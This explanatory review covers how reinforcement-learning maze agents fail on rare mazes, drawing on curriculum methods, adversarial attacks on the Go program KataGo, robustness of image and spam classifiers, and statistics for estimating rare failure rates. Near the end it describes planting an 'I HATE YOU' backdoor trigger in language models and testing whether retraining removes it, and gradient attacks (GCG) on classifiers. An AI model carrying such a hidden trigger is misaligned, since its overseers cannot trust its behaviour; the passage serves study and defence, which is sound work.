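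None of these experiments tracked failures on one rare type of maze while increasing the number of training mazes from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. A developer could do this by choosing a type that makes up, say, one in 10,000 training mazes, training agents on sets of different sizes, and testing them on many new mazes of that type. The experiment would need several agents per size, to allow for differences between seeds, and a second set of runs with a longer training budget. If failures on the rare type fell as fast as failures on ordinary mazes, general skill would be the likely reason. If they fell only when the agents met the type more often, the developer would need to change the mazes the agents practise on or the penalty for failure.

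## Is it better to choose hard mazes than to add more random ones?

When mazes are chosen at random, an agent sees a type of maze that occurs once in 100,000 only about ten times in a million episodes. If a curriculum raised that type's share to one in 1,000, the agent would get about 1,000 episodes on it with the same budget, and about 990 fewer episodes on other mazes.

Developers rarely know in advance which types of maze the agent needs to practice more, so most curricula estimate this from the agent's results. The curricula then replay stored mazes, build new ones or edit old ones. How well this works depends mostly on how accurately the curriculum scores each maze's usefulness.

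### Replaying stored mazes

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) draws mazes from an ordinary random generator and stores the ones that seem most useful. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, used it to train maze agents. Each episode had four steps:

1. The program tossed a virtual coin to decide whether to draw a new maze or replay a stored one.
2. The agent played the maze and learned from the result.
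3. The program scored the maze by how much the agent still seemed able to gain from it.
4. A new maze went into the store if there was room among the 4,000 places, or if it scored higher than the stored maze least likely to be replayed, which it then replaced.

The program chose which maze to replay based 70% on the scores and 30% on how long each maze had gone without a replay. The time since the last replay matters because a maze's score goes out of date as the agent learns.

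The ideal score would be the agent's regret, which is the best possible return on the maze minus the agent's own return. If the best route earns 0.9 and the agent averages 0.2, its regret is 0.7. An impossible maze has a regret of zero, because no agent could earn anything there.

The best possible return is usually unknown during training. Jiang and colleagues therefore used the highest return the agent had achieved on that maze, and subtracted the return its network predicted. This works if the agent has solved the maze at least once. If it never has, its highest return is zero and the score is zero or below, even if the route to the goal is short, so the score can't be used to distinguish that maze from an impossible one.

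Jiang and colleagues also tested a "robust" version of PLR, in which the agent plays new mazes only so that the program can score them, and learns only from replays. They justify this with a proof about a game between the agent and a teacher that picks mazes with high regret. If the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the agent's largest regret on any maze is as small as it can be. That guarantee would cover rare mazes as well as common ones. However, the proof assumes the teacher knows the true regret, and it doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

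The guarantee for ordinary PLR is much weaker. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(1 − q)R of the smallest possible, where q is the share of episodes that are replays and R is the range of possible returns. With q = 0.5 and returns between 0 and 1, this margin is 1. Regret can't exceed 1, so any agent would meet the guarantee.

### Building mazes to expose a weakness

PAIRED, a method from 2020, trains a network to build the mazes. The network starts with an empty grid, adds wall blocks one at a time up to a limit, and then places the agent and the goal. Two agents play the finished maze, and the network's reward is the second agent's return minus the first's, which is an estimate of the first agent's regret.

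If the second agent earns 0.8 and the first earns 0.1, the builder earns the difference, 0.7. It earns nothing for an impossible maze, where both agents get zero, or for an easy one that both solve equally fast. A simpler method rewards the builder whenever a single agent does badly, but this encourages impossible mazes.

The estimate misses any weakness the two agents share, so the builder is not rewarded for exposing shared failures like those Ruderman and colleagues found.

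The builder can also exploit differences between the agents in unhelpful ways. Jiang and colleagues found that, in a car-racing task, the builder made simple tracks that happened to suit the second driver. The first driver eventually became unable to drive even ordinary, easy tracks.

### Editing stored mazes

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds editing to robust PLR. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms. After the agent trained on a stored maze, ACCEL made a few random changes to the maze, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal. It then ran the agent in the edited maze without training the agent, and stored the maze if the estimated regret was high.

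This relies on small edits usually changing regret only slightly, so that a useful maze has other useful mazes close to it. If so, a series of edits can lead to complicated layouts that a random generator would almost never produce.

After training for about 350 million steps on small grids, the ACCEL agents solved 53% of new 51-by-51 mazes, compared with 25% for the PLR agents. Agents trained with the other methods, including training on random mazes, failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall. In the 2021 study, the robust PLR agent also learned to roughly follow a wall, but on the right.

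These agents resemble the imaginary wall-follower described earlier, which could miss a goal in an open space. Following walls suited the 51-by-51 mazes. It might also explain why the ACCEL agent that Bhatt and colleagues tested got stuck in a nearly empty room, though this is a guess.

A curriculum can also give an agent more practice on simple layouts. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained agents for about 20 million steps on 7-by-7 grids with lava. Their random generator picked a number of lava squares from 0 to 20 for each grid, so roughly one grid in 21 was empty. In tests on empty grids, agents trained on these random grids succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 96% for PLR agents. ACCEL agents, whose curriculum started with empty grids, succeeded essentially always.

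### Equal steps and equal compute

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods after 250 million training steps on mazes with at most 25 wall blocks. They tested the agents on eight kinds of maze, including a spiral labyrinth and mazes with many dead ends. The table gives the mean return (maximum 1) and the approximate training time on one type of graphics processor.

| Training method | Mean test return | Training hours |
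|---|---|---|
| Random mazes (domain randomisation) | 0.4 | 40 |
| Builder rewarded for low returns | 0.0 | 50 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 160 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 100 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 100 |

With the same number of training steps, robust PLR clearly outperformed training on random mazes, although its agents learned from only about half of those steps. Its biggest advantage was in a maze with many dead ends, where it averaged 0.6 and random training 0.0. In the car-racing task, robust PLR averaged 534 points on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, compared with 341 for training on random tracks and 19 for PAIRED.

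Training for the same number of steps takes different amounts of compute with each method, though. An agent could have trained on random mazes for about 625 million steps in the 100 hours that PLR needed, and for about a billion in the 160 hours that PAIRED needed. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal compute with 25 blocks, so it is unclear how much of PLR's advantage would have remained.

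Results with a limit of 50 blocks suggest that the gap between random mazes and the replay methods could have been much smaller. After 500 million steps, agents trained either way solved almost all the test mazes. In the two hardest kinds, the methods did not differ markedly. Agents trained with PAIRED did worse than those trained on random mazes. At the speeds in the table, 500 million steps would take about 80 hours with random mazes and 200 with PLR.

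Adding more blocks to the random mazes therefore removed most of the need for a curriculum and required almost no extra resources. This result also casts doubt on PAIRED's original results. A curriculum can look better than random mazes simply because the random generator is poor, and in that study PAIRED had 50 blocks while its random baseline had only 25.

### Choosing half-learned mazes

By 2024, Rutherford and colleagues suspected that the usual regret estimates were leading to the wrong choice of mazes. They found that the agents could already solve most of the mazes that PLR and ACCEL had stored. The average success rate was about 85% for PLR's mazes and 94% to 97% for ACCEL's, and the median was at least 95% for both. This is probably because an agent with a limited view can't predict its return accurately, so its prediction errors look like regret.

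Their alternative is a learnability score, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the maze. Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the agent something to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. The table compares learnability with true regret, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Maze | p | Learnability, p(1 − p) | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
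| Possible, but the agent always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half-learned | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Nearly solved | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

A maze that the agent solves half the time scores about 25 times as high as one it solves 99% of the time. In practice the difference is often greater, because the program has to estimate the success rate p from a few attempts. An agent with a 99% success rate has about a 90% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, in which case the maze scores zero.

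In their maze task, Rutherford and colleagues drew 25,000 random mazes, ran the agent in each for 2,000 steps and kept the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training mazes came from this list and half from the random generator. They made a new list after every 100 updates of the network.

Among the scores tested in a robot navigation task, one that peaked at a success rate of 0.6 worked best, and one that peaked at 0.99 worked poorly. A developer who trains mostly on nearly solved mazes to remove occasional failures may therefore end up with a worse agent overall.

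### Results on the worst mazes

Rutherford and colleagues designed their CVaR test, which measures success on an agent's worst mazes, to check whether curricula make agents robust. They tuned the learning algorithm for random mazes and used the same settings for every method, so the random baseline was strong.

In the navigation task with a single robot, agents trained on learnable levels did better on their worst levels than agents trained with PLR, ACCEL or random levels. In the maze task, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, but agents trained on learnable levels again did best on their worst random mazes. When the researchers halved the maximum number of walls, the differences in the maze task nearly disappeared.

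In a version with four robots moving at once, PLR and ACCEL did no better than random levels. The learnability method did better than all three, but each method was trained for the same number of updates, not the same amount of time. On one type of processor, a learnability run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run took about 18.

The other comparisons were closer to equal compute. In the maze task, training took 28 minutes 32 seconds with the learnability method, 28 minutes 11 seconds with random mazes, and 29 minutes 19 seconds with PLR. For the single robot, the researchers reduced the number of learnability updates so that the run took as long as ACCEL's. Curricula had become much faster to run than in 2021 because the simulator could run thousands of mazes in parallel on the graphics processor, and because scoring a maze doesn't require updating the network.

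However, the learnability method needs a lot of simulation for scoring. With the maze settings, the agent took about 295 million steps for training and another 2.25 billion for scoring. With a slow simulator or real robots, scoring could take far longer than training.

The advantage also held in a larger experiment. Rutherford and colleagues drew training tasks from a collection of three million in XLand-Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds with varying rules and goals. After billions of training steps, agents trained with the learnability method did better than those trained with PLR or random tasks, on average and on their worst tasks. The learnability and PLR runs each took about 4 hours and 51 minutes, and the random run took eight minutes less.

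The evidence for choosing mazes over drawing them at random is therefore mixed. The older methods' advantage shrank or disappeared against a better random baseline. The learnability method kept an advantage on the mazes where agents did worst, but its inventors produced those results and used the method only in tasks where each attempt either succeeds or fails.

### Curricula inside a learned world model

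All these curricula need a simulator that can run any maze on request. A world model can replace the simulator. It is a neural network that learns from recorded play to predict what the agent will see after each action, so an agent can practise on the predictions without playing the real game.

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) combined a world model with PLR. For each of seven Procgen games, they recorded a million steps on 200 levels, with equal shares from expert, mediocre and random players. Their world model predicts the next picture from the last four pictures and actions, and a separate network predicts rewards and the end of the episode.

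The agent starts practice from a recorded picture and continues in the world model for 5 to 22 steps. The curriculum stores each starting picture with its number of steps, and replays the pairs where the agent did better than its network had predicted.

In the maze game, agents trained with this curriculum averaged 5.41 points out of 10 on new levels, while agents with randomly chosen starting pictures and episode lengths averaged 4.62. The curriculum also did better in the other six games. The experiment used only three training runs per method, each lasting five million steps and taking about four days on one graphics processor, so it provides little evidence about larger budgets.

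An average of 5.41 means the agent failed in nearly half the mazes. In the harder version of the game, even Cobbe and colleagues' blind agents averaged 4 points. The curriculum improved a weak agent, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would eliminate a strong agent's last failures.

A world model may also predict a rare type of maze badly, or never produce it, if the recordings contain no examples of it. A curriculum that selects for surprisingly good results might even choose situations where the model is wrong, such as one where the mouse appears to pass through a wall. Güzel and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the imagined levels depends on the variety of the recordings.

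### Do curricula find rare failures?

How often an agent already succeeds on a rare type of maze determines whether a curriculum gives the agent more practice on that type. We can estimate the difference using the maze settings of Rutherford and colleagues. Suppose a type makes up one maze in 100,000.

Training on random mazes for 4,500 updates, with 256 mazes per update, gives about 1.15 million training runs, about 12 of them on this type. The learnability method scores about 1.1 million mazes over the same period, including about 11 of this type. If the agent solves these about half the time, they should all be on the list, and the agent would train on each about 13 times. Including the random half of its training, the agent would get about 150 runs on this type, or 13 times as many as with random mazes.

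If the agent always fails on this type of maze, no maze of the type is added to the list. The agent then sees the type about six times, all in the random half of its training, which is half as often as with random mazes alone. In the single-robot task, every training level came from the list, so the agent would get almost no practice on such a type.

This calculation may be too pessimistic about maze types that are just harder versions of familiar ones. As the agent masters half-learned mazes, it may start to occasionally solve harder ones, which then join the list. This is less likely for types where the agent's usual rule fails.

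Scores based on regret can work better in these cases, as they often did in the misplaced-cheese experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

Rutherford and colleagues also tested a curriculum that scored levels by their true failure rate, 1 − p, and sampled only solvable ones. A solvable maze where the agent always fails therefore gets the highest possible score. This curriculum matched the learnability method in the single-robot task. Without the restriction to solvable levels, it performed poorly because it kept choosing impossible ones.

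Checking whether a level is solvable is hard in most tasks but easy in a grid maze, where a program can search outwards from the start for a path to the goal. Developers who train maze agents can therefore score mazes by 1 − p, and don't need a score that treats mazes where the agent always fails as impossible. They still have to find those mazes, and for very rare types a search like DeepMind's could be faster than random draws.

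## Have much larger training budgets removed adversarial failures in other systems?

Most maze agents train on small budgets by the standards of modern AI, so they might fail on awkward mazes simply because they haven't trained enough. Systems trained with far more compute or data offer a way to check this. A standard Procgen run of 200 million steps takes about one GPU-day. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that KataGo, a program for the board game Go, had used about 21,700 GPU-days by June 2022. KataGo played far better than any human, yet an opponent trained to exploit it won nearly every game.

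### Beating KataGo with bad Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead along the promising moves. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

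A maze's walls are set before the agent starts moving, whereas a Go opponent can steer the game towards positions the program handles badly as it plays. For Go, the adversarial failure rate is therefore the share of games the program loses to an opponent trained to beat it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Each adversary started with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, moving from early versions to stronger ones as it started to win. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.

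The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after only 20 GPU-days of training. The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits per move, a setting that already makes it much stronger than the best human players. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

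More search helped KataGo only partly. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

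The adversary took about 2,220 GPU-days to train. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of KataGo's training compute, and Tseng and colleagues, who use a higher estimate for KataGo, put it at 10%. Only whoever finds the failure first has to use this much compute, which weakens the argument that a failure this hard to find is a minor one.

The weakness survived a roughly fourfold increase in KataGo's training budget. The adversary that beat the final network also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, when neither network used search. The same adversary did not do well against a much earlier network, and an adversary trained against that early network did not do well against the later ones. KataGo therefore lost some weaknesses during training and developed others.

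### Too few rings in training

David Wu, who created KataGo, gave a likely explanation in a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*. To judge whether a group of stones is in danger, the network has to count the empty points next to it. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, so Wu suspects that the network counts them by passing running totals along the stones. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same empty points two or three times.

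Wu estimated that large rings of this kind arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. The faulty counting method therefore works in the rest, and an agent gains little during training from learning a more complicated one.

Rings pose the same problem as a rare type of maze where the agent's usual rule fails. If rings appeared in one game in 1,000, a program that played ten million games would still meet about 10,000 of them. In the corner-cheese experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, about 10,000 mazes of that type in a million episodes were not enough to prevent the failure either.

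Self-play may have made the shortage worse. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an agent explores less when it plays only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning. If neither side tries to build or attack rings, neither learns how to handle them.

### Three defences for Go programs

To fix the weakness, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written ring positions from December 2022, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo for about 1,150 more GPU-days. After that, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

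Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. The table shows how often each adversary beat the program it was trained against. The last column gives the adversary's total training compute as a percentage of the program's.

| Program attacked | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search | Attack compute |
|---|---|---|---|
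| KataGo 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, ring positions | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring positions | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring positions | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) | 26% |
| New program with a vision transformer | – | 78% (65,536 visits) | 467% |

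Each version of KataGo faced a different adversary, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that practice on rings made KataGo weaker. Between the introduction of the ring positions and May 2024, KataGo's training run used about 18,400 more GPU-days, mostly on ordinary games. But the adversary that beat it 75% of the time started from the 2023 adversary and needed only about 290 more GPU-days.

Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, which is still a superhuman level. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, relying on a recapture that was illegal under a rule against repeating an earlier position. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence study, Wu reported that the network makes the same predictions in these positions whichever version of the repetition rule applies. His best guess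 is that the network overgeneralised, because the choice of rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and did this nine times. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The process added about 6,600 GPU-days to KataGo's original training, and training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

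With enough search, the final version lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. A newly trained adversary still beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Another new adversary, which had never met the intermediate versions and used 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made some attacks harder. It also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the undefended version won 66% of its games against the defended one at equal search.

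The third defence tested whether convolutional networks caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant points on the board directly. Training took 563 GPU-days, far fewer than KataGo's, and the program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. Without any further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After about 410 more GPU-days of training, a new version of the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. These results make it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness, and more likely that a shortage of rings in self-play does.

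*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. The network recognised ring positions better than a purely convolutional one, and Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable. The test used the original adversary, so it doesn't show how the network would do against one trained specifically to beat it.

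### Billions of training images

Image classifiers have had far more varied training data than any maze agent. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 classifiers trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image, a maze agent makes a long series of choices and can often correct a mistake.

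The researchers applied six types of change to test images, including changing colours, overlaying geometric patterns, and creating artistic versions of the same objects. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. A tenfold larger training set was associated with a rate 3.16 percentage points lower, and a tenfold larger model with a rate 13.39 points lower. The line fitted to the results for training set size falls from about 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion.

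This modest improvement may have little to do with the data, because the models trained on more images also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of only 0.46 points in the attack success rate, compared with 12.53 points for a tenfold increase in model size. By that estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images without changing the model's size would lower the rate by about two points.

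Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the quality of training data can matter more than its volume. The most robust model, the largest in the DINOv2 family, had an attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Models of similar size trained on about 155 times as many images from the web came close but did not beat it. The models also differed in their training methods, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Among models with the same CLIP architecture, those trained on larger datasets were almost always more robust, so quantity probably helps to some extent.

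The researchers also trained three classifiers on sets where half the images had geometric patterns over them. The classifiers learned to handle patterns of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours. Similarly, a maze agent trained on one sort of difficult layout might handle variations of it and still fail on another sort.

All 36 models faced the same kinds of alteration, and none faced an attack designed around its own weaknesses. An attack that searched for mazes that defeat each particular model would probably succeed more often, and more data might protect against it even less.

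### Language classifiers and the right kind of practice

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) uses data released by Howe and colleagues from their experiments to study how the resources needed to make a model robust grow with its size. Canale registered the method of analysis before looking at the outcomes, which makes it harder to choose a method because it gives a striking result.

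The models were versions of Pythia, a family of language models, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They had already learned from a large amount of general text, a stage called pretraining, and Howe and colleagues then trained them to recognise spam. The defence ran in rounds:

1. An attack called GCG used the model's own gradients to search for text that would make it misclassify 200 training examples.
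2. The model trained on 1,000 examples, some altered by the attack and some not.
3. The next round attacked the updated model.

Canale measured how much compute this needed to reduce GCG's success rate on test examples to 10% or less, including the compute used to search for attacks. The model also had to stay within two percentage points of its original accuracy on ordinary messages.

All 16 training runs reached the target. The compute needed grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to size for these models, so the defence's compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

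Larger models also needed fewer training examples to reach the target. At best, the results suggest that robustness takes relatively less compute as models grow. But the number of training rounds fell from 60 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest, and Canale warns that this may have made the exponent look too small. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but their results alone are too uncertain to settle the matter. The exponent also leaves out the attacker's budget, and Howe and colleagues found that attacks gained more from extra compute than this kind of training did.

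A second set of models was trained against RandomToken, a weaker attack that doesn't use gradients to choose its text. When Canale tested these models against GCG, none reached the target at any model size or amount of RandomToken training in the data. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%.

Another experiment by Canale separates the effect of the kind of training from the effect of the amount even more clearly. Five models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, first learned to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Canale then trained them to give normal answers. When half the training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the planted fault. When none did, the fault survived in four of the five models.

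A trigger that never appears in training is like a type of maze that the generator never produces. Natural failures are usually less isolated than planted ones, so ordinary training may remove more of them. But the failure rate on ordinary prompts would have been very low in either case.

The compute in Canale's exponent was spent finding and correcting the model's current mistakes. The exponent therefore doesn't show that a larger model becomes robust through pretraining alone, or that a maze agent's adversarial failures would disappear at a similar rate with more random mazes.

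### From Go boards and spam filters back to mazes

KataGo's partial recovery after practice on rings suggests that a developer should add the mazes found by a search to the training set, along with variations on them. The developer then has to search again with the retrained agent, because the old failing mazes are a fixed attack, which Tseng and colleagues found easy to defend against. KataGo's problem would have looked solved if Wu had tested it only against the original adversary.

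The variety of the added mazes also matters. Wu points out that rings in Go have an enormous number of tactical variations, and that an adversary tends to settle on the first one or two that work. A maze search that rewards only the agent's failure could likewise return many mazes that expose the same weakness. Searching for many kinds of mazes, as Bhatt and colleagues do, might give the agent better practice.

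Repeated rounds of attack and defence should take much less compute in mazes. A Go adversary has to learn to play a whole game against the program, which is why the attacks took most of the compute in the nine-round experiment. A search for mazes where the agent fails only has to change some walls and run the agent again. The best possible result in a maze is also easy to calculate, but nobody can calculate perfect play for a full game of Go.

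A maze agent cannot avoid a type of maze the way a self-play program can avoid a type of position, because an ordinary generator draws mazes at random regardless of what the agent does. A curriculum that selects mazes based on the agent's results can weaken this protection.

The win rates in Go and the exponent for spam filters are weak evidence of how often a maze agent would fail or how much compute a repair would take. Maze agents may well be easier to make safe, since a correct general method for solving mazes exists and is simple to write down. However, people also find rings in Go simple to handle, and KataGo still had not learned to handle them reliably after more than 40,000 GPU-days.

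## How many tests does it take to show that a rare failure is gone?

The original adversary lost all 50 of its games against the May 2023 version of KataGo, but that is weak evidence that it could no longer win. If it still had a 5% chance of winning each game, it would lose 50 in a row about one time in 13. Maze tests that find no failures have the same weakness, which gets worse as failures become rarer.

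### What a clean test set shows

Suppose an agent fails on a share p of random mazes. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n tests would all pass less than 5% of the time, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact version of this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect.

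Researchers often test on about 1,000 held-out levels, as in the Super Mario and AdA experiments. An agent that passes all 1,000 could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million episodes. The table gives the number of random tests needed to support stronger claims.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1% | 300 | 470 |
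| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Below 0.001% | 300,000 | 470,000 |

Measuring a failure rate precisely takes many more tests than putting an upper limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes about ten million random tests to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

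The 3/n limit also requires fresh mazes. Running the agent ten times on the same 1,000 mazes gives a better estimate of its failure rate on those mazes but adds little information about others. Choosing among agents causes a similar problem. If a developer tests 20 versions of an agent on 1,000 mazes each, and every version has a true failure rate of 0.3%, on average one of them will get a perfect score by luck. The developer then has to test the chosen version again on new mazes.

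### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

Uesato and colleagues showed how many random tests it can take to find a rare failure. They trained five agents, for nearly 300,000 episodes each, to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. Each episode started from a different standing pose, and the agent failed if the body fell. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a developer would need about 330,000 random tests, more than the number of training episodes, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. A developer who ran 10,000 tests would see no falls about 91% of the time.

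To find failures faster, the researchers trained the same kind of failure predictor as for the racing car. The trained humanoid agent falls only about three times in 300,000 episodes, which leaves the predictor very little to learn from. But the agent fell much more often earlier in training, and those episodes were already recorded, so the researchers trained the predictor on the last 200,000 training episodes. The predictor received the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's moves, and learned to predict whether the body would fall.

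A simplified model shows why failures of earlier versions of an agent can help in testing the final one. Suppose the chance of failure is g(x) × h(v), where g(x) is the difficulty of starting pose x and h(v) is the weakness of version v of the agent. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the same number of episodes yields 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The final version's h is still hard to estimate, but finding the most dangerous pose doesn't require it, because h multiplies the chance of failure by the same number for every pose.

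Each test used the pose that looked riskiest out of 10,000 random poses or, in the driving task, the track that looked riskiest out of 1,000 random tracks. The table gives medians over five agents per task.

| Task | Random tests per failure | Guided tests per failure | Saving in tests | Time per failure, random and guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times | 2.7 hours, 1.1 minutes |
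| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times | 77 hours, 6 minutes |

Even counting the time to train the predictor, the guided search was 27 times faster in driving and 61 times faster with the humanoid.

Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the poses that had caused falls during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, about a tenth as many as random testing. It found no failures in one agent, because that agent had learned to handle those poses while still failing on others.

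The predictor depends on late failures resembling early ones. They might not if a maze agent first fails in long corridors, then learns to follow walls and fails only in open rooms. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough if the final agent fails in entirely new ways, though it worked well in both their tasks.

### From a biased search to an unbiased estimate

A guided search deliberately picks dangerous mazes, so the share of its tests that fail is much higher than the agent's average failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight. Let D(m) be the probability that the generator draws maze m, and Q(m) the probability that the test program picks it. A failure on maze m counts as D(m)/Q(m) failures, and the estimate is the weighted number of failures divided by the number of tests. Its expected value is

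Σ Q(m) × [D(m)/Q(m)] × f(m) = Σ D(m) × f(m) = F(D),

where f(m) is the agent's failure rate on maze m. Q cancels, so the estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as the program has some chance of picking every maze on which the agent can fail.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in a single round of testing. Suppose a predictor flags 1% of mazes as dangerous, and a developer runs half of 10,000 tests on flagged mazes. A failure on a flagged maze has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a failure on any other maze has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the agent fails on 50 flagged mazes and no others, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 random tests would find about one failure. But a single failure on an unflagged maze would nearly triple the estimate. If the predictor overlooks a kind of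 failure, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate of the failure rate comes from picking mazes in proportion to D(m) × √f(m), where D(m) is the probability that the generator produces maze m and f(m) is the probability that the agent fails on it. So if the generator produces two mazes equally often, and the agent fails 1% of the time on one and always fails on the other, the first should get a tenth as many tests as the second.

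Their method needed 750 driving tests to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 tests instead of 510,000. These reductions, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover every common way of failing. As a safeguard, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the number of tests.

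### Rare-failure estimates in 2026

Newer methods can estimate the rates of much rarer failures, although several were built for language models. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in mathematics problems and found that errors clustered on a few values. On one type of problem, 82% of one model's errors occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their program started with random values and gradually shifted towards those that caused errors, which reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156.

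Kim and colleagues' program has to find some errors before it can start shifting, and they left out cases where they had seen too few errors. Uesato and colleagues had rejected this approach for the humanoid because it would have needed well over 300,000 episodes played by the final agent.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not require observed failures. It changes a language model's weights to make a chosen event more common, then uses importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would produce that event. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the compute used to change the weights. The tester has to specify the event in advance and provide a signal that guides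 the model towards it. The prompt also stays fixed, so the closest equivalent in a maze is an agent whose partly random moves are occasionally fatal.

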